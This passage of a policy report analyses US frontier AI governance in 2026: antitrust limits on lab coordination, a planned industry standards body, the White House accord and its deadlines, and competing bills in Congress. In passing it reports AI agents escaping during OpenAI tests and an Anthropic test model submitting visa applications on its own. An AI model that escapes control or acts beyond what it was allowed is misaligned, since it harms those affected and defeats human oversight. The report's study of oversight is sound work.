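The law does protect some cooperation, so the antitrust risk depends on what the companies do together. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts apply the rule of reason to joint research ventures and standards organisations. Those that notify the government are liable only for a successful plaintiff's actual losses, instead of three times that amount. Holland & Knight consider this protection partial. The antitrust agencies have also said companies may share cybersecurity information.

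| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each admits outside evaluators on its own | Little, since there is no agreement between competitors |
| Share information about cyberattacks | Low, because the agencies have said this is allowed |
| Do safety research together | Usually modest, under the rule of reason |
| Write a common testing standard | Higher if the standard shuts out competitors |
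| Agree to limit training or delay releases | High, and possibly illegal whatever the motive |

Some antitrust experts and smaller competitors said existing law already allowed companies to coordinate against catastrophic risks. OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver for the three companies to talk about safety. They may be right that talking needs no waiver, but Amodei's second step would also have competitors agree on limits, even though he described his request as a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

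If a law set those limits instead, companies that obeyed it would not be making an agreement with one another. That would largely avoid the antitrust problem, but it would also turn a plan for industry coordination into government regulation.

### Ferguson's suspicion of "moat digging"

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, responded to the companies' requests on 15 September. Speaking for himself, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He warned that this could be "moat digging", business slang for an established company creating barriers to keep competitors away.

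A large company can have good reasons for either request, but the two together are more worrying. Regulation raises the cost of entering the market, and an exemption lets the companies already there compete less. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson said in August that competition between model developers was "pretty ferocious" and cited their near-weekly releases as evidence. His main concern then was monopoly in chips, energy and construction. An agreed slowdown would weaken competition between developers, the part of the market he thought was healthy.

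Accounts differ on how much the companies wanted. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a "broad exemption" that they had raised with Congress and federal regulators, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's narrow waiver. A waiver for sharing test results would protect established companies much less than one for delaying releases, so the wording matters more than the fact that large companies asked for it.

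Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said the dispute was about who writes the rules, not whether AI needs any. Cohere had its own interest in the outcome because its safety framework had scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed. A demanding common standard might therefore require more changes from Cohere than from the companies writing it.

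### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on the FINRA-style plan Hassabis had published in July. The Information reported nine days later that the three companies tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

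OpenAI's statement, the strongest evidence of the body's status, described work in progress. No launch announcement from any of the three companies was known by early December, so accounts that treat the Authority as already operating are premature.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are unknown. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but the plan reported in September did not include it.

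The Authority could gain considerable influence by certifying auditors. A company that pays an auditor can already choose a lenient one, and three companies that control certification could keep the strictest auditors out of the market. An independent board, which Hassabis proposed in July, might prevent this, but the companies have not confirmed that the Authority will have one.

It is also unclear how the Authority would work with CAISI, the US government's own testing office. CAISI has apparently been renamed, as Britain's AISI lists a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among the technical authorities it works with. A private body would need the government's help to run classified tests, but it could examine dangers that the June executive order leaves out, such as pathogens. One possible division of labour is Britain's, where AISI says it will help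 companies develop good practices that could later inform formal standards, but does not want to impose requirements itself.

Only the three founders are known to be involved, and all three mainly sell access to closed models. Hassabis had wanted representatives of open-source developers on the board. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, his rules would have covered frontier models "no matter their country of origin or whether they are open or closed". He did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

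Without federal backing, the Authority could not compel American developers either. Zhipu, which publishes the GLM models, is unlikely to volunteer, since its founder Tang Jie argues that security comes from broad access. An American open-weight developer might have less choice if large customers began to insist on certification. It would then have to pass tests written by three companies whose paid products compete with its free models.

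### The accord, clause by clause

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump issued an executive order the same day telling the government to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. He called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary. The National Law Review notes that it imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

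Each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also promises to ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), which would apply to accidents like the one in July. The accord covers training, a stage of development that some lawyers think the EU's AI Act does not cover. But Meta and Nvidia, which publish open weights, can't monitor the copies that other people run.

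An internal team at each company must check that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.

The company must also work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are intended to do, so if Tamarack's are meant to catch only the crudest attacks, an auditor could find that they work perfectly. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes one independent or which methods to use. No one outside the company has to approve the auditor or see the report. In Illinois, by contrast, large developers will have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of their audits from 2028.

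Finally, an independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. This should make it harder for managers to suppress a bad report before a profitable launch. However, The National Law Review notes that the accord does not specify what the committee should do about a serious problem. In 2023, OpenAI's directors found that their formal authority counted for little when the company's staff and main investor opposed them.

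The accord adds more checks, but no clause forbids a company from releasing a model while a problem remains or gives anyone a specific duty to stop. In Seoul in 2024, companies had promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, and accepted that it "may make sense" to put the four steps into law later. The president's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), another case Holland & Knight cite, oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity.

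### Deadlines and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord set no dates for these steps. On 3 December, officials met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, and the White House then announced some dates (CNA, 2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire the external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
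| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet and review compliance |

Oddly, companies have to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. A good auditor could use that month to help improve the standards, but it would then be reviewing some of its own work. The companies will also probably choose their auditors before the Standards Authority can certify any.

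The officials belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this gave the government until 12 February 2027 to settle how it should handle the technology. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run the task force's working group on the accord.

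The Force agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting. One of its first cases was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and a vice chair of the Force, is building a system for laboratories to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force's leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification". A threat may persuade a company to report an accident that would come out anyway, but it may also discourage the company from looking for problems that nobody else has noticed. Aviation deals with this by separating incident reports from legal liability and having an independent body investigate. *Beyond Training* recommends both for AI.

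### Could the FTC punish a broken promise?

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, defends the accord partly because it may be less voluntary than it looks. The companies made their promises publicly, so the FTC might be able to act against one that broke them.

The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which generally means claims likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Ferguson said in August that in AI the FTC had concentrated on companies that promised more in their marketing than their products delivered. The accord could help the FTC because the companies say in it that they want to build "trust with customers and the public", which would make it harder for them to argue that they had never meant customers to rely on their promises.

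Some promises would be much easier to enforce than others. If Tamarack announced in January that it had hired an auditor when it had not, the FTC could prove the statement false. If Tamarack promised "robust" controls and its agents escaped, the FTC would have to show that the controls had not been robust, a word the accord doesn't define. A promise that a board committee will "aim to" meet in January is weaker still, because the committee could fail to meet without breaking it.

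For a first deception, the FTC can usually obtain only an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. A company could also announce that it was leaving the accord. Customers could then no longer claim that its earlier promises misled them about its later conduct, so the FTC could at most police statements the company made while it was a member.

Enforcement would also depend on officials with several roles. Ferguson is one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which helps the signatories implement the accord, and his agency would have to sue them if they broke it. Cato itself has doubts about the arrangement and asks whether a favourable audit would protect a company from legal action, and whether officials might use export controls instead, as they did against Anthropic in June. In its view, the lack of clear limits gives the government too much freedom to punish companies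 without justification.

### The accord's defenders and critics

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Mark Zuckerberg called the accord a "significant positive step", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord Amodei signed fell far short of the mandatory testing he had asked for in June, and Sacks could treat it as a reason not to go further.

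Cato makes a more detailed case for it. Companies can change their controls as the technology changes, without waiting for a regulator to revise its rules. Auditors can find a faulty procedure before it causes harm, and no agency has to license them. If something does go wrong, the auditors' reports could help a court decide whether the company was reckless or had followed the best practice of the time.

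That last benefit requires auditors who can see enough and write down what they find, and the accord guarantees neither. A law could require independent audits and leave the technical methods to experts, as The National Law Review suggests, while keeping much of the flexibility Cato praises. Such a law would also cover a new laboratory that had never signed the accord. Cato acknowledges the problem of newcomers, and answers that courts might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care. This could take years of lawsuits, and smaller companies would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

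The week before the signing, Bill Gates said that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The companies' uneven record on earlier promises supports him, but the accord improves on the White House commitments of 2023 in one respect, by setting dates when outsiders can ask whether a company has hired an auditor.

### What an industry scheme can deliver by itself

*Beyond Training* examines the limits more systematically. It covers 20 ways to govern models once people are using them, and identifies which would be a central means of control, or "lever", under each of four arrangements. National regulation has seven levers, agreements between countries have five and control by cloud platforms has ten. Industry self-regulation has one, keeping models' written-out reasoning legible.

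Another 12 measures, including identifying customers, filtering output and switching a model off, could play a supporting role under self-regulation. The large companies already use these, so an agreement would mainly turn current practice into a minimum standard for its members. That would still be worth having if it stopped a company from cutting back on the measures when under pressure to launch.

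The three measures that self-regulation rules out for lack of a trusted verifier are technical ways of proving which model a computer ran, and two of them are years from ready for ordinary use. All three would let Tamarack's auditor confirm that customers were getting the model it had tested. But the study's definition of self-regulation excludes schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, and its author accepts that these could raise the ratings. The accord's auditors and the Standards Authority might therefore achieve more than the single lever suggests, if they are independent of the companies in practice.

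The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement. A second person checked how ready seven of the 20 measures were for use and agreed exactly on five.

Every request to a model hosted on a cloud platform passes through the platform's systems, so the platform can identify the customer, limit use or cut off access, whatever the model's developer does. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, did not sign the accord. If they had signed, the accord would have covered many customers who use other developers' models, including open-weight models on rented servers.

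## The bills before Congress (July–December 2026)

Members of Congress were drafting binding rules for frontier models months before six companies signed the White House accord. By early December 2026, Congress had three competing bills that would give the government power to block a dangerous model. None had become law, and only one had formal bipartisan backing in its latest form.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

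The oldest of the three bills, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft included mandatory outside audits, whistleblower protections and civil penalties, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which is narrower than the draft, on 23 July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

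The bill covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, the same threshold as California's SB 53. Its duties increase with the developer's size (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report safety incidents. The very largest would also have to hire private auditors, called independent verification organisations, to keep assessing how they manage risk. A new Commerce Department official, the under secretary for AI security, would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, license the auditors and review incident reports.

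Companies would therefore still decide much of what goes into their frameworks. Thezvi pointed out that the bill doesn't require them to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level.

The Commerce Secretary would have one much stronger power. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This would cover unreleased models, such as most of those that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July. But because the risk must be imminent, officials who had a worrying test result and no sign of an approaching disaster might not be able to act.

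### A revision and two stricter bills

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

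The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. A discussion draft followed about two weeks later. Senator Mark Warner had proposed a different measure with the same name in July. On 3 December Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

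Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the newsletter Transformer. The table combines their account with the descriptions of the July bill.

| | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties for larger ones | Frontier developers; no change of threshold reported | Frontier developers; threshold not reported | Frontier developers; threshold not reported |
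| Who writes the standards? | Companies, within minimum requirements set by Commerce | No binding federal safety standards | Government | A new Commerce regulator sets up the evaluations |
| Who tests or checks? | Licensed verifiers, for the largest developers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers |
| Is approval needed before release? | No | No | Models must meet federal standards | Yes |
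| Who can block a model? | Commerce Secretary, in an emergency | Government | Commerce Secretary | Government, by refusing approval |
| Do stronger state laws survive? | New state duties barred in three areas | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the SAFE draft, government evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally or released it. Anthropic could dismiss the evaluators it had promised to admit, but a company could not dismiss government evaluators, who would also have no client to lose. However, the government would have to compete with AI companies to hire specialists.

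The draft would let CAISI, the government's testing office, require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or the resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require a specified amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Since a law would impose these limits, companies would face little of the antitrust risk they would run by agreeing among themselves to slow down. Limits on resources would be easier to enforce, since inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can measure abilities.

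Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after the president signed the bill, although the Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the president signed it in March 2027, the main rules would start in September 2028. Regulators need some of that time to write standards and recruit staff. But less than a year passed between the launch of GPT-5 and the attack on Hugging Face, so the standards could be out of date by the time they took effect.

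MONITOR would create a licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does, but the White House says companies need no permission to release a model. A statute would at least settle whether they do. Senator Schiff had argued in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside AI companies were a promising idea and that a law should require them everywhere.

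### Which open-weight developers the bills would reach

The FRONTIER threshold could miss very capable open models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so training a model like it on 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. Yet V3 was the basis for R1, which came close to the frontier.

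A developer that trained a larger open model could cross the threshold and still avoid the heaviest duties. Thezvi notes that the full licensing scheme applies only to companies with both very high revenue and very high AI spending. A laboratory that gives its models away might spend heavily on AI but have little revenue.

The open-source advocates' objection that officials could later move the thresholds applies to this bill, because the under secretary could adjust them by rule. The sponsors have defended the bill's scope as narrow, and Obernolte said it "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That answers the complaint that the bill would burden small developers now, but not the advocates' objection about later changes.

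Their fear is reasonable, because the DeepSeek example gives a regulator a good reason to lower the threshold. Congress could let officials raise it but not lower it. That would reassure open developers, but dangerous models would increasingly fall outside the law as training became more efficient. Congress could also let officials lower the threshold only for models that had failed a published test of dangerous abilities. This would tie the change to evidence, though someone would first have to test models that the law didn't yet cover.

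### What an open-weight developer could obey

After publishing its weights, Tamarack could still obey an emergency order to stop deploying the model by closing its download page and shutting down its own servers, even if other people's copies kept running. It could not obey an order to make sure nobody used the model. The FRONTIER power to restrict "development, deployment or internal use" applies to the developer's own activity, so an order under it looks closer to the first kind.

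After release, Tamarack could meet some duties, such as reporting incidents it heard about, but it could not monitor published copies. The early checks in SAFE and MONITOR therefore matter most for open weights, and a licensing agency would have good reason to ask for more evidence from a developer that planned to publish its weights.

Liability could be a greater obstacle than any test. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a fault causes one in every 1,000 copies of a model to break into someone's system each year, and each break-in does $1 million in damage. With 20,000 copies in use, the expected damage is $20 million a year. A developer that hosts its model can fix the fault after the first break-in, but Tamarack might keep paying for years for damage done by copies that nobody had updated.

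This would give Tamarack a strong reason to test before publishing, which is the purpose of liability. It could also make publishing uninsurable, even for a model that passes every required test. The effect depends largely on whether the final text covers copies that other people have modified, the question that divided supporters and opponents of SB 1047. Congress could limit the developer's liability to faults present in the original weights and make whoever altered or ran a copy responsible for the rest.

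### State laws as part of the bargain

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, was industry's main potential gain from a federal bill. Companies would accept federal duties in exchange for not having to follow different rules in each state.

The Senate had rejected preemption without such a trade in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The June 2026 draft proposed a shorter one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that 203 state legislators from 42 states also opposed the moratorium and expected technology companies to use it in court against state laws.

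The July bill would have restricted state laws on fewer subjects but apparently dropped the time limit. Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. A separate clause protected state rules for minors. Lawyers could have disputed whether "new" spared laws that states had already passed, such as the Illinois audit requirement.

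Thezvi described this preemption as permanent and warned that if the under secretary had no interest in enforcing the law, nobody else could, because the states would have lost their power to act. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia criticised the FRONTIER Act for a three-year freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit came from the June draft, and his objection applies even more strongly to a bar with no end date.

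Trahan's revision replaced the bar with a "federal floor", which would override only state laws weaker than the federal rule. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a state could not add a shorter deadline under the July approach. Under a floor, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline and California its 15-day one, but a state that allowed 30 days would have to shorten its deadline.

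A floor also protects the public if federal officials do nothing, because states can enforce their own laws. But it gives companies less uniformity than they wanted. They could still follow the strictest state's rule everywhere, as long as no two rules conflicted. It can also be unclear which law is stronger. One state might require developers to publish audit reports, while federal law kept them confidential so that auditors could write frankly. Both rules would have a safety purpose, and a court would have to choose between them.

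### What industry supports

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, wants one national standard and estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, because CCIA assumes companies would adopt AI faster. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it provides little evidence about rules for a handful of frontier developers.

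CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, makes a better argument when he cites conflicting requirements. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied on the same panel that Congress could match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts.

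The frontier developers say they want federal rules, but their proposals differ in strength. Altman told reporters in July that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense". In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In the opinion piece *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than before. Other safety advocates also criticised the draft.

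On 30 November Amodei published a stricter outline. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists its main proposals:

- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally;
- independent tests, with government power to block a model that fails;
- evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's;
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to build its successor.

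These proposals resemble parts of SAFE and MONITOR, and are much tougher than the leaked draft as critics read it. The change may reflect Amodei's growing alarm, the criticism or the election result. A blog post commits Anthropic to much less than lobbying for a bill does, so its position will be clearer if it backs a bill with these powers.

Some lawmakers consider even the new outline too weak. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI, and their bill would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to oversee it.

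### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a narrower bill on the same day as FRONTIER. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system only if it cost more than $100 million in computing to train and its operator earned at least $500 million from offering it to others in the previous year.

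The second condition leaves a new model uncovered at launch, because it has no revenue from the previous year. The bill also seems not to cover the kind of accident that made it urgent. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, most of them running on a model the company had never sold.

Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. How affordable that is depends on the company's revenue, though Thezvi calls it highly affordable. An operator at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company earning $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day and could pay the fine from that. A court order or the threat of export controls would matter more to the largest companies.

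thezvi notes that the bill covers only hosted systems, so it avoids SB 1047's original problem with shutting down copies. A cloud company that earned enough from hosting an open model might therefore have to be able to switch off its own service, but the model's developer would not. He expects open-source advocates to worry that Congress will later remove the exception, and replies that a government determined to restrict open models already has other ways to do so. Export controls are one such way, but a new statute could still make a restriction easier to impose and harder to challenge.

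### The Senate draft and the charter plan

In September, Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that under the bill the government could block some releases and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The draft would also override state laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they published no text. In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, published in October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) thought a deal was still a long way off.

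Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed much stricter regulation but has not introduced it as a bill. Her proposal would treat AI companies like banks. Those worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. High-risk systems would need approval before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown. States could adopt stricter rules.

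Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a plan that would let companies own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. The separation is meant to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, but it could also exclude some of the companies best able to pay for open models. For example, it might stop Nvidia, which sells chips, from publishing open models. The plan doesn't define "AI company", so its effects are hard to predict.

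### After the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Lau and colleagues, the party will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

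The Democrats' House majority makes a federal ceiling on state laws less likely. Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, so she has less reason to offer preemption in exchange. Lieu, who will be the fourth-ranking House Democrat, has said he would reject a bill that prevented states from going further. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat. He wants federal safety standards with independent verification and fines.

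Passing a law will be harder. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto by President Trump would require Democrats to win over about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, if every member voted. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* notes that Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. A bill could still attract some Republican support. Maloy co-sponsors SAFE, and Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee before the election, favours a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

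Democrats also disagreed about which bill to pass and which committee should write it. Hakeem Jeffries, who was expected to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority.

The election also does not show which rules voters want. In an exit poll, 56% of respondents said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two issues. Voters also approved more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. Many may have cared more about electricity bills and construction than about who tests frontier models.

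If Congress passed SAFE or MONITOR in 2027, Trump's Commerce Department would be the first to use the new powers. Officials opposed to regulation might never block a model. They might also use the powers against companies they disliked, as critics of the informal reviews had feared in June. Clear standards and appeals to a court would help prevent such targeting. The bills' main protection against inaction is the provision that keeps stronger state laws in force.

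States may act before Congress does. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states. Some Republicans are also interested in state AI legislation. Fiefia, who was elected to Utah's Senate, plans to reintroduce a bill requiring published safety plans and incident reports. The bill failed in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable".
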